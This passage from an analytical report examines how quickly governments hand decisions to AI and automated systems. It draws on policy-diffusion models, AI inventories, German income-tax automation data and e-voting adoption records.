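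The most useful federal case is the border agency's face-matching service, which has processed more than 540 million travellers. Software compares a live image with passport and visa photographs, and officers step in mainly when the system fails or a traveller appeals. Otherwise, the software confirms identity without an officer, which is the top level of delegation. But confirming identity is only one step in admitting someone to the country, so the level depends on whether the forecaster is asking about the identity check or the decision to admit.

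The patent office's pilot is at the other end of the scale. Its AI searches for earlier inventions and sends applicants a list before an examiner looks at the file. Examiners still make the final decision, so formally the system only provides information. But an applicant who sees a discouraging list may withdraw before any examiner decides.

The study's categories of control and support don't match levels of delegation. It classifies NASA's Perseverance rover as support, although the rover chooses its own route on Mars, and the Postal Service's parcel-sorting system as control. The evidence for the federal pattern is also weaker than the text suggests. The study describes most federal systems as control-oriented, but its table marks only five of ten that way. The same table gives nearly identical parcel-handling figures for the postal system and a customs inspection system, which looks like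 a copying error.

### Most measures count use, and few count authority

In the table below, "mixed in" means that a measure includes systems at that level without marking them as such. The last row is for comparison.

| Measure | Latest figure | Informs | Recommends | Decides subject to review | Decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory, all entries | 3,611 uses (2025) | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in |
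| US inventory, high-impact | 445 uses (2025) | no | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in |
| Dutch register | 1,450 descriptions (June 2026) | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in |
| British register | 125 records | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in |
| Canadian register | 409 systems (November 2025) | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in | mixed in |
| Multi-country survey | 55–84% use generative AI (March 2025) | yes | partly | no | no |
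| Document traces | 4 of 10 sources (2026) | indirectly | no | no | no |
| US case studies | 30 deployments | described | described | described | described |
| Share of cases settled by machine (German income tax) | 16.7% (2024) | no | no | no | yes |

Only the last row measures how much deciding AI does. A forecaster who relies on another row can overestimate or underestimate it. Suppose a transport department builds fifty tools that summarise documents, while a benefits agency lets an existing system send out refusals that clerks used to sign. The inventory gains fifty entries, all from the transport department, although only the benefits agency has handed over any decisions. A count of high-impact systems can also fall while AI's authority grows, for instance when a department removes that label from a system whose recommendations its staff always accept.

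Growth in a government's AI inventory should change a forecast only slightly. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government has begun handing decisions to AI faster than before, and then learns that its inventory grew by half. Growth like that might be 90 per cent likely if delegation were speeding up and 80 per cent likely if it weren't, because agencies are buying chatbots and catching up on paperwork anyway. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 33 per cent.

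Now suppose the share of cases settled without an official has jumped. If such a jump were 60 per cent likely when delegation was speeding up and 20 per cent likely otherwise, the same calculation would give a 56 per cent chance that delegation is speeding up. The inputs are invented, but the gap between the two results is a good reason to look for data on case shares, even for a single agency. Sometimes it is enough to ask, as members of Baden-Württemberg's parliament did about tax returns.

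## How fast policies spread from one government to another

Once forecasters have a starting value, they need to estimate how fast policies spread. For more than fifty years, political scientists have measured how quickly laws spread from one government to another. Most of this work covers the American states, where fifty legislatures face similar problems and every law has a date. It counts the governments that adopt a policy but not the cases they later decide under it.

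### From ranking states to estimating a yearly chance

The study of how policies spread between governments is known as *policy diffusion*. *The Diffusion of Innovations Among the American States* (Baumgartner 2006) recounts that it began when Jack Walker, a young political scientist supervising interns in Michigan's state capital, noticed that lawmakers kept asking officials whether other states had already tried a programme. Walker's 1969 article counted a law as an innovation if it was new to the state adopting it, however common it was elsewhere. According to Boehmke and Skinner (2012), he scored states on how early they had adopted 88 policies. He also looked for groups of states that adopted policies in a similar order, and found regional groupings, along with signs that national professional associations carried ideas between distant states. A forecaster can use a score like Walker's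 to identify which states usually move first, but not to predict how long a new law will take to reach the rest.

Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, worked on the timing. She assumed that officials from states with a law meet officials from states without it, and that some of these meetings lead to another adoption. If A is the share of states that have adopted and L is the highest share that ever will, the share added in a year is

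b·A·(L − A)

where b measures how often a meeting leads to adoption. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to copy, and slow at the end because few states are left to persuade, which gives an S-curve. Gray fitted this equation to twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights. The fit was close for all of them, with b running from 0.05 for compulsory school attendance to 0.38 for old-age assistance.

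A close fit is not strong evidence of interaction between states, because a straight-line model without interaction did almost as well. Adding interaction made a significant difference for only six of the twelve laws. Some of the estimated ceilings were also wrong. The estimated ceiling was 149 per cent of states for merit systems in welfare departments, and 77 per cent for aid to families with dependent children, which every state adopted.

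By the 1980s, some researchers explained a state's adoption of a policy by its own politics and wealth, and others by what neighbouring states had done. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) combined the two explanations using *event history analysis*, which estimates the chance that a government that has not yet adopted a policy will do so in a given year.

1. List the governments that could still adopt, known as the risk set. It usually starts in the year of the first adoption anywhere.
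2. Make one row of data for each government in each year. Mark it 1 if the government adopted that year and 0 if it did not. A government that adopts leaves the risk set.
3. Use regression to estimate how the chance of a 1, known as the hazard rate, depends on conditions in that government in that year.

Berry and Berry followed the 48 mainland states from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted the first state lottery, to 1986. Adoptions made up 3.1 per cent of the 857 state-year observations in their main analysis. A government with a constant 3.1 per cent chance of adopting each year would have about a 27 per cent chance of adopting within ten years.

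A state's chance of adopting a lottery varied with the number of neighbours that had one and with the election cycle. In an election year, an otherwise average state had a 1.3 per cent chance of adopting if none of its neighbours had a lottery, 4.2 per cent if two did and 23.4 per cent if six did. In the year after an election, the chances were 0.1, 0.6 and 6.5 per cent. Berry and Berry had predicted that states run by a single party would adopt more readily, but found that they adopted less readily. The estimated effect of weak state finances was in the direction they expected but was not statistically significant.

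Yearly chances like these can be combined into a forecast. A state with weak finances and two neighbours that run lotteries has a 1.0 per cent chance of adopting one in the year after an election, 3.9 per cent in each of the next two years and 6.3 per cent in the election year. The chance that it goes all four years without adopting a lottery is 0.990 × 0.961 × 0.961 × 0.937, or 0.857, so there is a 14 per cent chance that it adopts one within the term. The same calculation will work for automated decisions, but with different yearly chances.

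### Why governments copy each other

Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, sorts the reasons into four mechanisms: learning, competition, imitation (which Gilardi calls emulation) and coercion.

Learning happens when officials use another government's experience to judge what a policy will do. Gilardi (2016) describes research by Craig Volden which found that US states were more likely to copy children's health-insurance programmes from states that had raised coverage while keeping costs low. As Karch (2024) points out in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, lawmakers can also learn that a policy helps them win elections, which it can do without achieving its goals.

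Competition happens when a government acts to avoid losing money or business to a rival. People who live near a state border can cross it to buy lottery tickets, so a state without a lottery loses money to a neighbor that has one. William Berry and Brady Baybeck re-examined the lotteries in 2005 and found that this fear of losing revenue influenced states more than learning did.

Governments imitate when they copy a policy because others have it, without checking its results. Venezuela copied Mexico's tax blacklist so literally that the Venezuelan law referred to the Mexican constitution and blacklisted Venezuela itself, which was on Mexico's list.

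Coercion happens when a more powerful government or organisation makes adopting a policy a condition of something another government wants. The European Union required applicant countries to adopt its body of law and reform their institutions. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* reports that this worked well until the 2004 enlargement and less well afterwards, because complying was too difficult domestically in countries such as Serbia and Turkey. Pressure from lenders has also had mixed results. One set of studies found no relationship between World Bank loans and pension reform, perhaps partly because lenders concentrate on the most reluctant governments.

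Policies can spread through several mechanisms at once. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of four: learning from earlier adopters, economic competition, imitation, and coercion.

The mechanism matters to a forecaster because each one depends on different information. A finance ministry that wants to *learn* from another country's automated tax assessments has to know how many were wrong, and that figure may take years to appear or never appear. A ministry that wants to *imitate* needs only to know that the other country has adopted them. If most governments imitate, automated decisions could spread well before anyone knows how good they are.

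Governments may adopt the same policy at the same time because the same shock hit all of them, such as a recession or a new technology that went on sale everywhere at once. A cluster of adoptions therefore doesn't prove that any government copied another.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a model in 1969 for predicting sales of new consumer goods. It separates outside pressure from imitation, and political scientists have since applied it to laws. Let F be the share of eventual adopters that have adopted so far. Among those that have not, the rate of adoption per year is

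a + b·F

The term *a* is outside pressure, which acts on every government from the first day, whatever the others do. The term *b* is imitation, which grows as more governments adopt. This is a hazard rate like the one for lotteries, except that it is the same for every government and depends only on how many others have gone first. Adding it up over time gives the cumulative share after t years:

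F(t) = (1 − e^(−(a+b)t)) / (1 + (b/a)·e^(−(a+b)t))

To get the number of adopters, multiply F(t) by the number that will ever adopt. To get the half-time, the point at which half of the eventual adopters have adopted, set F(t) to one half. The exponential term then equals 1/(2 + b/a), and taking logarithms gives

half-time = ln(2 + b/a) / (a + b)

When a is large, adoption is fast from the start and then slows. When a is small and b is large, few governments adopt at first, and then many adopt in quick succession.

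Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, estimated a and b for 81 policies that spread among the US states over roughly a century. The table shows three of these policies and the average. The last three columns show the results of applying the formula to Boushey's estimates.

| Policy | a | b | Eventual adopters | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
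|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory motorcycle helmets, 1967–85 | 0.314 | 0.957 | 53 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Charter schools, 1991–2004 | 0.018 | 0.625 | 39 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| Restaurant smoking bans, 1981–2000 | 0.014 | 0.192 | 37 | 4.7 | 13.4 | 23.8 |
| Average of all 81 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 42 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

The percentages are shares of eventual adopters, not of all fifty states, so half of the charter-school adopters means about 20 states.

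The helmet laws spread so quickly because the federal government tied highway money to them. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, are the closest of the three to an ordinary policy that states chose for themselves. Their yearly chance of adoption started at about 2 per cent and reached about 33 per cent once half of the eventual adopters had adopted them.

The article's main table lists the average a as 0.22, but the text and a second table give 0.02. The smaller figure must be right, because the standard deviation is only 0.05 and the highest value for any policy is 0.31. Using 0.22 would give a half-time of 1.5 years instead of 3.8.

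The second problem is that the article's equation multiplies b by the number of adopters, but the estimates only make sense if b multiplies the share. With 39 eventual adopters and a b of 0.625 per adopter, half of them would have passed charter-school laws within four months, but Boushey's data on those laws cover 13 years.

The average row also makes policies look faster than they usually are, because a few very fast policies pull up the average b. The estimates of b run from 0.03 to 4.75, and the half-time of a typical policy is longer than 3.8 years.

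Estimates for single policies are uncertain. For smoking bans, the estimate of b is 0.192, with a standard error of 0.118. With a unchanged, the half-time is about 10 years if b is one standard error higher and about 23 years if it is one standard error lower. The estimated number of eventual adopters, 37, could be off by 12 or more. For helmet laws, the estimate is 53 adopters, which exceeds the number of states.

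The formula divides by *a*, so it gives an infinite half-time when *a* is zero. For Amber Alerts, the public warnings that police issue when a child is abducted, Boushey's estimate of *a* rounds to zero and *b* is 3.012. Yet nearly every state had adopted the alerts within seven years. With no outside pressure, the model cannot produce a first adopter, so the forecaster has to start from a date when a few governments have already adopted the policy.

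### What makes a policy spread faster

Pressure from a higher level of government has the clearest effect. Boushey identified three policies that the federal government promoted through major grants or mandates, and their average a was 0.24, against 0.02 for the whole sample. Three is a tiny group, and the coding was deliberately strict, so other policies in the sample probably had some federal help. Outside the EU, countries have no equivalent of Congress above them, so a forecast about national governments should usually start with a low a. A common shock can still raise it. If every ministry can buy the same capable AI system in the same month, many may adopt it without copying each other.

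Simple policies with wide appeal also spread quickly. Boushey's eight child-welfare policies had an average b of about 1.3, while the five on professional licensing, which matter mostly to the professions concerned, averaged 0.27. Those averages correspond to half-times of about 3 and 12 years. Todd Makse and Craig Volden found a similar pattern in 27 criminal-justice policies: states were more likely to adopt a policy if its benefits were easy to see and it clearly improved on existing policy, and less likely if it was complex. Organised opposition slows adoption, as the tobacco industry's did with smoking rules. The differences between Boushey's subject areas fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so they justify only small adjustments to a forecast.

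Boushey argues that when national media coverage presents a problem and its solution together, as with Amber Alerts, many states adopt that solution at about the same time without waiting to see how well it works.

How a policy spreads also depends on how specific it is. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* uses the political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between a principle, such as efficiency in health care, and a concrete model, such as the private pension system that Chile pioneered. Governments tend to adopt models with few changes, while principles lead to fewer and more varied reforms. "Use AI to decide routine cases" is a principle, while a particular company's system for processing visa applications is closer to a model, so it could spread further in the same form.

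A policy can spread faster in law than in practice. Countries that trade heavily with partners who protect workers' rights tend to strengthen their own protections, but more in the laws they pass than in how they carry them out. If a forecaster uses the Bass model to predict when governments will pass laws permitting automated decisions, the decisions themselves will probably come later.

The causes of adoption also change as a policy spreads. Mallinson's *Policy Innovation Adoption Across the Diffusion Life Course* (2021) followed 566 policies adopted between 1960 and 2016 through five stages, from the first innovators to the laggards. Adoption by neighbouring states mattered early on, whereas adoption by states with similar political leanings mattered at every stage. States with less professional legislatures tended to adopt later, and wealth and population became more important as a policy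 spread.

Early estimates of how much neighbouring states influence policy adoption can be misleading. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) studied 83 policies that at least 42 US states had eventually adopted. For each policy, they ran an event history analysis on the first few years of adoptions, then repeated it as they added each later year with new adoptions. The estimated effect of neighbours swung widely until about 20 states had adopted. It was statistically significant at some point for only 22 of the 83 policies, and for some of those it gained and lost significance as more states adopted.

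Published findings about why policies spread have sometimes changed as more governments adopted them. In 2018 Mallinson and a colleague found that medical-marijuana laws were spreading among ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when they repeated the study with later adoptions. Findings about state lotteries held up better, even though the number of states that had adopted one grew from 27 by 1986 to 44 by 2013. A study of the first ten governments to let AI agents decide benefit claims will mostly show why early adopters act, and the next thirty may have different reasons for adopting.

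### Policies that never caught on

All of Boushey's half-times come from policies that at least ten states had adopted before 2009, and earlier researchers usually required twenty. This is a serious weakness, because the estimates measure only how fast a policy spreads if it spreads. When only two or three governments have tried an idea, a forecaster first needs to know how often new ideas spread at all.

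Boushey also left out a large group of policies with long gaps between adoptions because his statistical method could not produce estimates for them, which made the spread of policies look even faster. His sample is a convenience sample, drawn mostly from policies that other researchers had already chosen to study, and it includes too many recent criminal-justice laws. However, he found that crime policies spread at much the same speed as the rest.

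Researchers call the tendency to study mostly policies that spread widely *pro-innovation bias*. To measure it, Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) needed a set of policies that included failures, so they studied all 43 national interstate compacts, which are formal agreements that states can join. Eight had 41 or more members. Twenty had ten or fewer, and five of those had only one member and so had never taken effect.

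Only 23 of these 43 compacts, or 53 per cent, got past ten states, so a cutoff like Boushey's would have removed nearly half of them. This figure could be too low or too high as a base rate for new policies in general. A compact is of little use until other states join, which may keep membership lower than for ordinary laws. But every compact on the list already had an agreed text and at least one member, and many policy ideas never get that far.

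Even a rough base rate for whether policies catch on changes a forecast a great deal. Suppose fifty governments could adopt a new form of automated decision, and a forecaster expects adoption to follow the charter-school curve, which gives about 20 adopters after five or six years and 39 eventually. If the idea has only a 53 per cent chance of catching on, and about three governments adopt it otherwise, the expected number at five or six years falls to 12. A good forecast gives both outcomes with their probabilities, because the actual number will probably be close to 20 or close to three rather than 12.

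Leaving out failures also distorts estimates of what causes adoption. When Karch and colleagues analysed only the 19 compacts that at least 20 states had joined, the effect of neighbouring states was more than twice as large as in the full set, and the effect of complexity was more than four times as large. The number of earlier adopters had almost twice as much effect in the full set. Professional bodies such as the Council of State Governments had a significant effect only when the failures were included. A forecaster judging a new policy should therefore give less weight to whether neighbouring governments have adopted it, and more to how many governments have adopted it and whether a professional network is promoting it.

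Event history analysis can partly correct this bias with a *cure model*. An ordinary model assumes that every government will eventually adopt a policy, while a cure model estimates separately whether a government will ever adopt it and, if so, when. Mallinson and Jansa recommend it most for policies whose adoption has levelled off, since a government that looks like a permanent holdout may still adopt if its politics change.

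### Policies that governments later dropped

Most diffusion models also assume that adopters never reverse their decision. Gray acknowledged that Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia had all revoked their compulsory school attendance laws, but her sources did not record repeals systematically. She also counted a state as an adopter even after a court had declared its law unconstitutional. The Bass model cannot represent reversals either, because its cumulative curve can only rise.

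In 1976, Congress ended the threat to withhold highway money from states without motorcycle helmet laws, and many states then repealed or weakened their laws. The fitted curve for 1967 to 1985 doesn't show this reversal because it counts only each state's first adoption, so it stays near its ceiling throughout. Policies that spread through coercion may be especially easy to reverse, since some governments adopted them only to avoid a penalty.

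To predict how many governments will be using a system, rather than how many will ever have tried it, forecasters have to subtract reversals. The *reversal rate* is the number of reversals divided by the total years that adopters spent using the system. If 20 governments have adopted a system, the reversal rate is 3 per cent a year and no other governments join, about 15 will still be using it after ten years, because 0.97^10 is about 0.74. Legislation is a poor guide to the reversal rate for software, so forecasters have to estimate the rate from records of systems that governments have switched off.

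### How AI laws are spreading

According to *Regulating AI* (2026), US states had enacted one AI-related law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. That is growth of about 84 per cent a year, or a doubling roughly every 14 months.

These figures can't go into the Bass model because they count laws instead of states. One legislature can pass ten laws in a session, but an adoption curve would count that state once. AI laws also differ widely in purpose. Some may permit an agency to automate decisions while others forbid it, so a rising total doesn't show whether states are handing over more authority or restricting it more tightly.

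The spread of AI committees is easier to interpret, because each state either has one or doesn't. *Regulating AI* counts 31 states that have set up a body to study AI and recommend policy, 18 of which have published reports. That is more than the 20 or so adopters at which Mallinson and Jansa's estimates began to settle, though only for some policies. A researcher who knew the year each state created its committee could estimate a and b and compare them with the values for charter schools. But states define these bodies loosely, so the count depends on what qualifies as a committee.

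*Regulating AI* cites research finding that states with an AI committee were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. The committees may have prompted the laws, or legislators who already wanted to regulate AI may have created both. If the committees did prompt the laws, the spread of committees is an early sign of more rules on AI, some of which could slow the handover of decisions to AI systems.

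## What the record of digital government shows

A law permitting automated decisions takes effect on a single date, but agencies need years to build the systems that make them. United Nations surveys covering 25 years show how quickly government services went online. German auditors and ministries have documented how one tax administration then moved from electronic forms to decisions made by software.

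### Reach

The UN's E-Government Development Index rates each country from 0 to 1 by averaging its scores for online services, telecommunications and human capital, such as education. The average across countries rose from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675 in 2026, according to Xinhua's news report *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). In the 2026 survey, 151 of 194 countries scored above 0.50, which counts as high or very high, and ten scored below 0.25. The table combines these results with the earlier counts in the United Nations' *Global Trends in E-Government* (2024).

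| Edition | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries rated high or very high | 87 | 104 | 113 | 126 | 133 | 138 | 151 |
| Countries rated low | 32 | 32 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 10 |

The share of countries rated high or very high rose from 45 to 78 per cent in twelve years, about 2.7 percentage points a year. But six countries dropped a group between 2022 and 2024, and seven did between 2024 and 2026. The UN attributes the first six drops to conflict and its aftermath, and partly to its own difficulty in getting data and reaching government websites.

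The series is only roughly comparable over time because the UN changes what the index measures. In 2024 it replaced broadband subscriptions with affordability in the telecommunications score, which rose by 19.9 per cent. It also added a measure of people's ability to use online government to the human capital score, which fell by 7.2 per cent. The index is a simple average of three scores, so of its 0.028 rise in 2024, telecommunications added 0.038, online services added 0.007 and human capital subtracted 0.017. Better online services therefore account for only about a quarter of the rise.

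Even the online services score does not measure whether officials or software make decisions. Its five parts cover the institutional framework, the services offered, the content, the technology and public participation. A country can score well on all five while clerks settle every application by hand. Germany came twelfth in the 2024 index, with 0.92 for online services, though officials still worked on five of every six income-tax cases that year.

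The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a similar index with the same limitation, since it scores countries on their policies and initiatives. The average score rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025, according to Global Government Forum's *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026). Governments are much better at developing digital strategies than at implementing them, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, an EU website's summary of the OECD's findings. An index that gives credit for strategies will therefore probably overstate what governments have put into practice.

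### Authority

Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) explains that an act of July 2016 let German tax offices assess tax entirely by machine and set minimum standards for the software. But the tax offices had started years earlier. Baden-Württemberg phased in its risk filter from the 2007 tax year, and the state's auditors found that software had assessed 2 per cent of 2008 cases fully automatically. A forecaster who dates adoption by the 2016 law would therefore place it at least eight years after the first fully automated cases.

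The 2 per cent comes from Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Arbeitsweise der Veranlagungsstellen für natürliche Personen* (2012), which also shows how misleading an official automation figure can be. The tax administration's statistics showed that 23 per cent of employees' cases and 5 per cent of other income-tax cases had passed the risk filter without a warning, or 11 to 12 per cent of all these cases combined. The auditors drew 700 of these supposedly automatic cases at random and found that officials had already done substantive work on 90 per cent of them. Officials had mostly been answering warnings from an earlier program, but sometimes they had corrected obvious errors in advance so that the filter would not interrupt them. The fully automatic cases were in a separate category, and the administration didn't know how many there were because its software could not count them.

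More recent figures come from Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* for the state and from the Deutscher Bundestag paper for the whole country.

| Income tax | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baden-Württemberg, returns filed electronically | 73.2% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| Baden-Württemberg, cases decided automatically | 12.6% | 12.9% | 15.9% |
| Germany, returns filed electronically | 76.6% | 78.8% | 81.1% |
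| Germany, cases decided automatically | 12.9% | 14.3% | 16.7% |

The automatic share rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year in Baden-Württemberg, slightly more slowly than in the country as a whole. The state's share barely moved in 2023 and rose by three points in 2024, so a forecast based on only one year's change could have been far too low or far too high. The federal government's answer includes no target with the national figures.

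The national increase came mostly from software deciding a larger share of the electronic returns it received, rather than from more electronic filing. Assuming only electronic returns can be decided automatically, software decided 16.8 per cent of them in 2022 and 20.6 per cent in 2024. Had the 2022 rate held, growth in electronic filing would have raised the automatic share of all returns by only 0.8 points, instead of the actual 3.8.

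The equation that Gray fitted to American state laws can help show whether automation is speeding up. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, ln(A/(1 − A)) rises by a constant amount, b, each year, where A is the share decided automatically. The table applies this to Baden-Württemberg, including the 18 per cent that its finance ministry reported for 2025.

| Year | Automatic share | ln(A/(1 − A)) | Average rise per year since the row above |
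|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2% | −3.89 | |
| 2022 | 12.6% | −1.94 | 0.14 |
| 2024 | 15.9% | −1.66 | 0.14 |
| 2025 | 18% | −1.52 | 0.15 |

The share of income-tax cases decided by software rose by about 0.8 percentage points a year before 2022 and by about 2 points in 2025. This is consistent with an S-curve whose underlying growth rate is almost constant, since yearly gains increase in the early part of such a curve. If the share keeps following this curve, software would decide half of the state's income-tax cases by about 2036.

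The ceiling is a guess, though. If only 60 per cent of cases can ever go through without an official, the four data points fit nearly as well, and the share reaches half in about 2041. The starting point is also uncertain. The auditors rounded their 2 per cent and measured it when the offices had assessed only about 80 per cent of that year's cases, with the hardest still to come. If today's official figure still includes cases that officials have prepared, the right comparison for 2008 is 11 or 12 per cent, and automation hardly grew for fourteen years. The ministry told the state parliament that no official was involved in the 18 per cent, which counts against this. Checking several hundred files again, as the auditors first did, would show whether the figure includes such cases.

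### What the software lets through

The federal audit office's *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Vollzug der Steuergesetze* (Bundesrechnungshof, 2012) describes how the filter works. The software compares the amounts on a tax return with fixed limits and with the previous year's amounts. An official must check any amount that is too high or has changed too much. The software also sends officials some first-time claims and a random 2 per cent of cases, and everything else goes through without an official checking it.

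So when the software decides alone, it mostly accepts what the taxpayer has declared. A person decides the doubtful cases. Approvals are probably much easier to automate than refusals, because people rarely appeal when they get what they asked for. Testing this would require yearly figures on approvals and refusals from other countries, which are hard to find.

Accepting claims this way let errors through. The federal auditors examined deductions for the 2009 tax year in seven tax offices. The filter had raised no warning about 76 per cent of the claims for travel to work, and in 52 per cent of those the working days or the distances were clearly too high. The auditors concluded that the filter's limits worked like flat-rate allowances, which anyone could claim without meeting the conditions. Mistakes also carried over, because the software treated an amount accepted one year as already checked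 the next.

Officials did no better on the cases they received, making errors in 36 to 68 per cent of the flagged claims, depending on the type of deduction. These were presumably the harder cases, so the comparison doesn't show that software was more accurate. But officials weren't carefully checking every return before the filter was introduced. Several offices had cleared backlogs by holding "wave-through days", when staff accepted certain returns without checking them.

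The federal auditors said the filter broke the law, because tax offices have a duty to look into implausible claims. The finance ministry replied that no administration had the staff to check every return and that the remaining risk was acceptable in minor cases. Parliament's 2016 act kept the filter but required tax offices to examine a random sample of cases thoroughly and review the system regularly.

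Those safeguards were weak in practice. Auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate examined 488 randomly selected assessments and found faults in 60 per cent. Officials had checked these cases no more thoroughly than others, although the national working groups that adjust the filter relied mainly on them. The state tax authority said it had since trained its staff and expected better results.

More than a decade of critical audits did not lead to withdrawal, and the automatic share kept growing. One possible reason is that most of the mistakes favoured taxpayers, who therefore had little reason to complain. In the Rhineland-Palatinate cases, the offices had set tax about €184,000 too low and only about €9,000 too high. Officials had handled those cases, but software that accepts people's claims is likely to err in the same direction. Software that wrongly refuses benefits would probably draw more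 complaints.

### Failed projects

In 2003 Richard Heeks, who studies technology in developing countries, estimated that about 85 per cent of e-government projects there failed wholly or partly. The abstract of his paper *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* states only that the majority fail, and attributes this to the gap between a project's design and conditions on the ground.

The 85 per cent figure is a rough estimate that is more than twenty years old and did not come from a representative sample of projects. It also covers poorer countries, so it may not apply to the governments now most active in automation. A better estimate would require governments to check how their projects turned out, but according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, few OECD governments even evaluate whether their AI tools are effective.

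The word "partly" also makes the estimate hard to turn into a probability, because a project that partly fails can still make decisions. The German filter would arguably count as a partial failure, since federal auditors found that it did not meet the tax offices' legal duties, yet the system behind it now settles one in six income-tax cases. Treating 85 per cent as the chance that a government will not automate would therefore greatly underestimate adoption. The estimate is more useful for forecasting whether a system will achieve what its sponsors promised.

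When digital government projects fail completely, the main effect is delay. Germany's federal and state governments worked for thirteen years and spent almost €400 million on FISCUS, a project to give every state compatible tax software, but it failed. In June 2005 the finance ministers approved a successor, KONSENS. They expected largely uniform software by 2012, roughly twenty years after FISCUS began. Some states made progress on the second attempt by joining a group that already shared working software, which was quicker than building everything again.

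### Official targets

The 2012 target for KONSENS is one of the few official digital targets here with both a deadline and a known result. In January 2012, the federal auditors judged that largely uniform software was within reach. They also found that the core programs would be modernised late, that individual projects had repeatedly missed their deadlines and that a limited budget put further products at risk. A later Bundestag paper still lists outdated IT among the weaknesses of German tax administration. The governments seem to have come close to sharing software, but not to modernising it.

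Germany took years to agree on numerical targets for tax enforcement. A 2006 law required the federal finance ministry and the states to set common targets, but by late 2007 they had agreed only on general aims, such as prompt assessments of high quality. Parliament changed the law in 2009 so that each state could negotiate separately. Three states had specific targets for 2011, and all the states had them for 2025, with 153 targets in total. The early targets covered processing times and the number of cases completed, and the auditors objected that a fast assessment can still be wrong. A forecaster should expect governments to make more progress on what they measure, and speed is easier to measure than accuracy.

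The British government, by contrast, met its target for publishing records of algorithmic tools, but the target covered only tools that departments had found themselves. Such a target is easier to meet than one for replacing a national tax system, and the UAE's target for AI agents may be easier too. These cases are too few to establish a base rate.

### From online form to automatic decision

We can also use Germany's tax record to estimate the time between putting a service online and letting a machine decide its cases. In 2005 taxpayers filed 15 per cent of income-tax returns electronically. The share of cases decided automatically passed 15 per cent between 2023 and 2024, about eighteen years later. Electronic filing passed 30 per cent in 2009. If the automatic share follows the S-curve above, it will pass 30 per cent nationally in 2029 or 2030, about twenty years later.

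The gap was far shorter for the first automatic decisions, which Baden-Württemberg was making for tax year 2008, if not earlier. Forecasters should therefore assume a gap of a few years before a government first lets software decide some cases alone, and closer to two decades before software decides a substantial share.

Getting forms online did not guarantee automation. Taxpayers file about 97 per cent of German corporation-tax returns electronically, a much higher share than for income tax. Yet Bavaria only piloted a risk filter for companies between November 2021 and July 2022, according to Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Veranlagungsstellen für Körperschaften*, and Baden-Württemberg listed introducing one among its work for 2024. Both states were using a filter for employees' returns more than a decade earlier. A company's tax affairs are harder to check against simple limits, so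 the kind of case probably matters more to automation than the share of returns filed online.

Electronic filing rates also differ by type of applicant. In Bavaria, tax advisers filed 97.9 per cent of their clients' returns electronically in 2024, against 73.6 per cent for people who filed without an adviser, according to Bayerische Steuerverwaltung's *Jahresbericht 2024 der bayerischen Steuerverwaltung* (2024). People without advisers are likely to have simpler cases, which are the easiest to automate, but a larger share of them still file on paper. An agency that persuades or requires them to file online could automate more quickly than the overall filing rate suggests.

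Software also needs facts to check a claim against. Germany required pension providers to report payments electronically from 2005, but they could not send the first reports until the government had issued taxpayers' identification numbers in 2008. About 120 million reports, covering four years, arrived at once in autumn 2009, and officials had to reopen closed cases. Other countries have similar problems, and only two-thirds of the countries in the OECD's 2026 outlook reported widespread use of systems that let agencies exchange data.

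Because the eighteen-year figure comes from one country and one tax, a forecaster should treat it as the middle of a wide range, perhaps ten to thirty years. The shorter end fits agencies that already receive reliable data from employers, banks or other agencies and whose cases are mostly simple approvals. The longer end fits agencies whose officials still have to read documents to check whether a claim is true.

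## How often countries adopted electronic voting and gave it up

German tax offices kept their risk filter through more than a decade of critical audits, but governments sometimes abandon a technology after using it in earnest. Electronic voting provides one of the best records of how often that happens. Running elections is a core function of the state, the dates of many countries' first and last electronic votes are known, and researchers have tracked the technology's use across most of the world. The term covers machines that record votes in polling stations, scanners that count paper ballots, and online voting. These systems don't decide tax or benefit cases, but they replace work that officials did by hand, and a serious error could put the wrong party in power.

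### How many countries stopped

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, keeps the widest list of countries that have used e-voting. Of the 178 countries in its *Use of E-Voting Around the World* (2023), 34 were using e-voting and 11 had abandoned it, so 24 per cent of the 45 countries that had adopted it had stopped.

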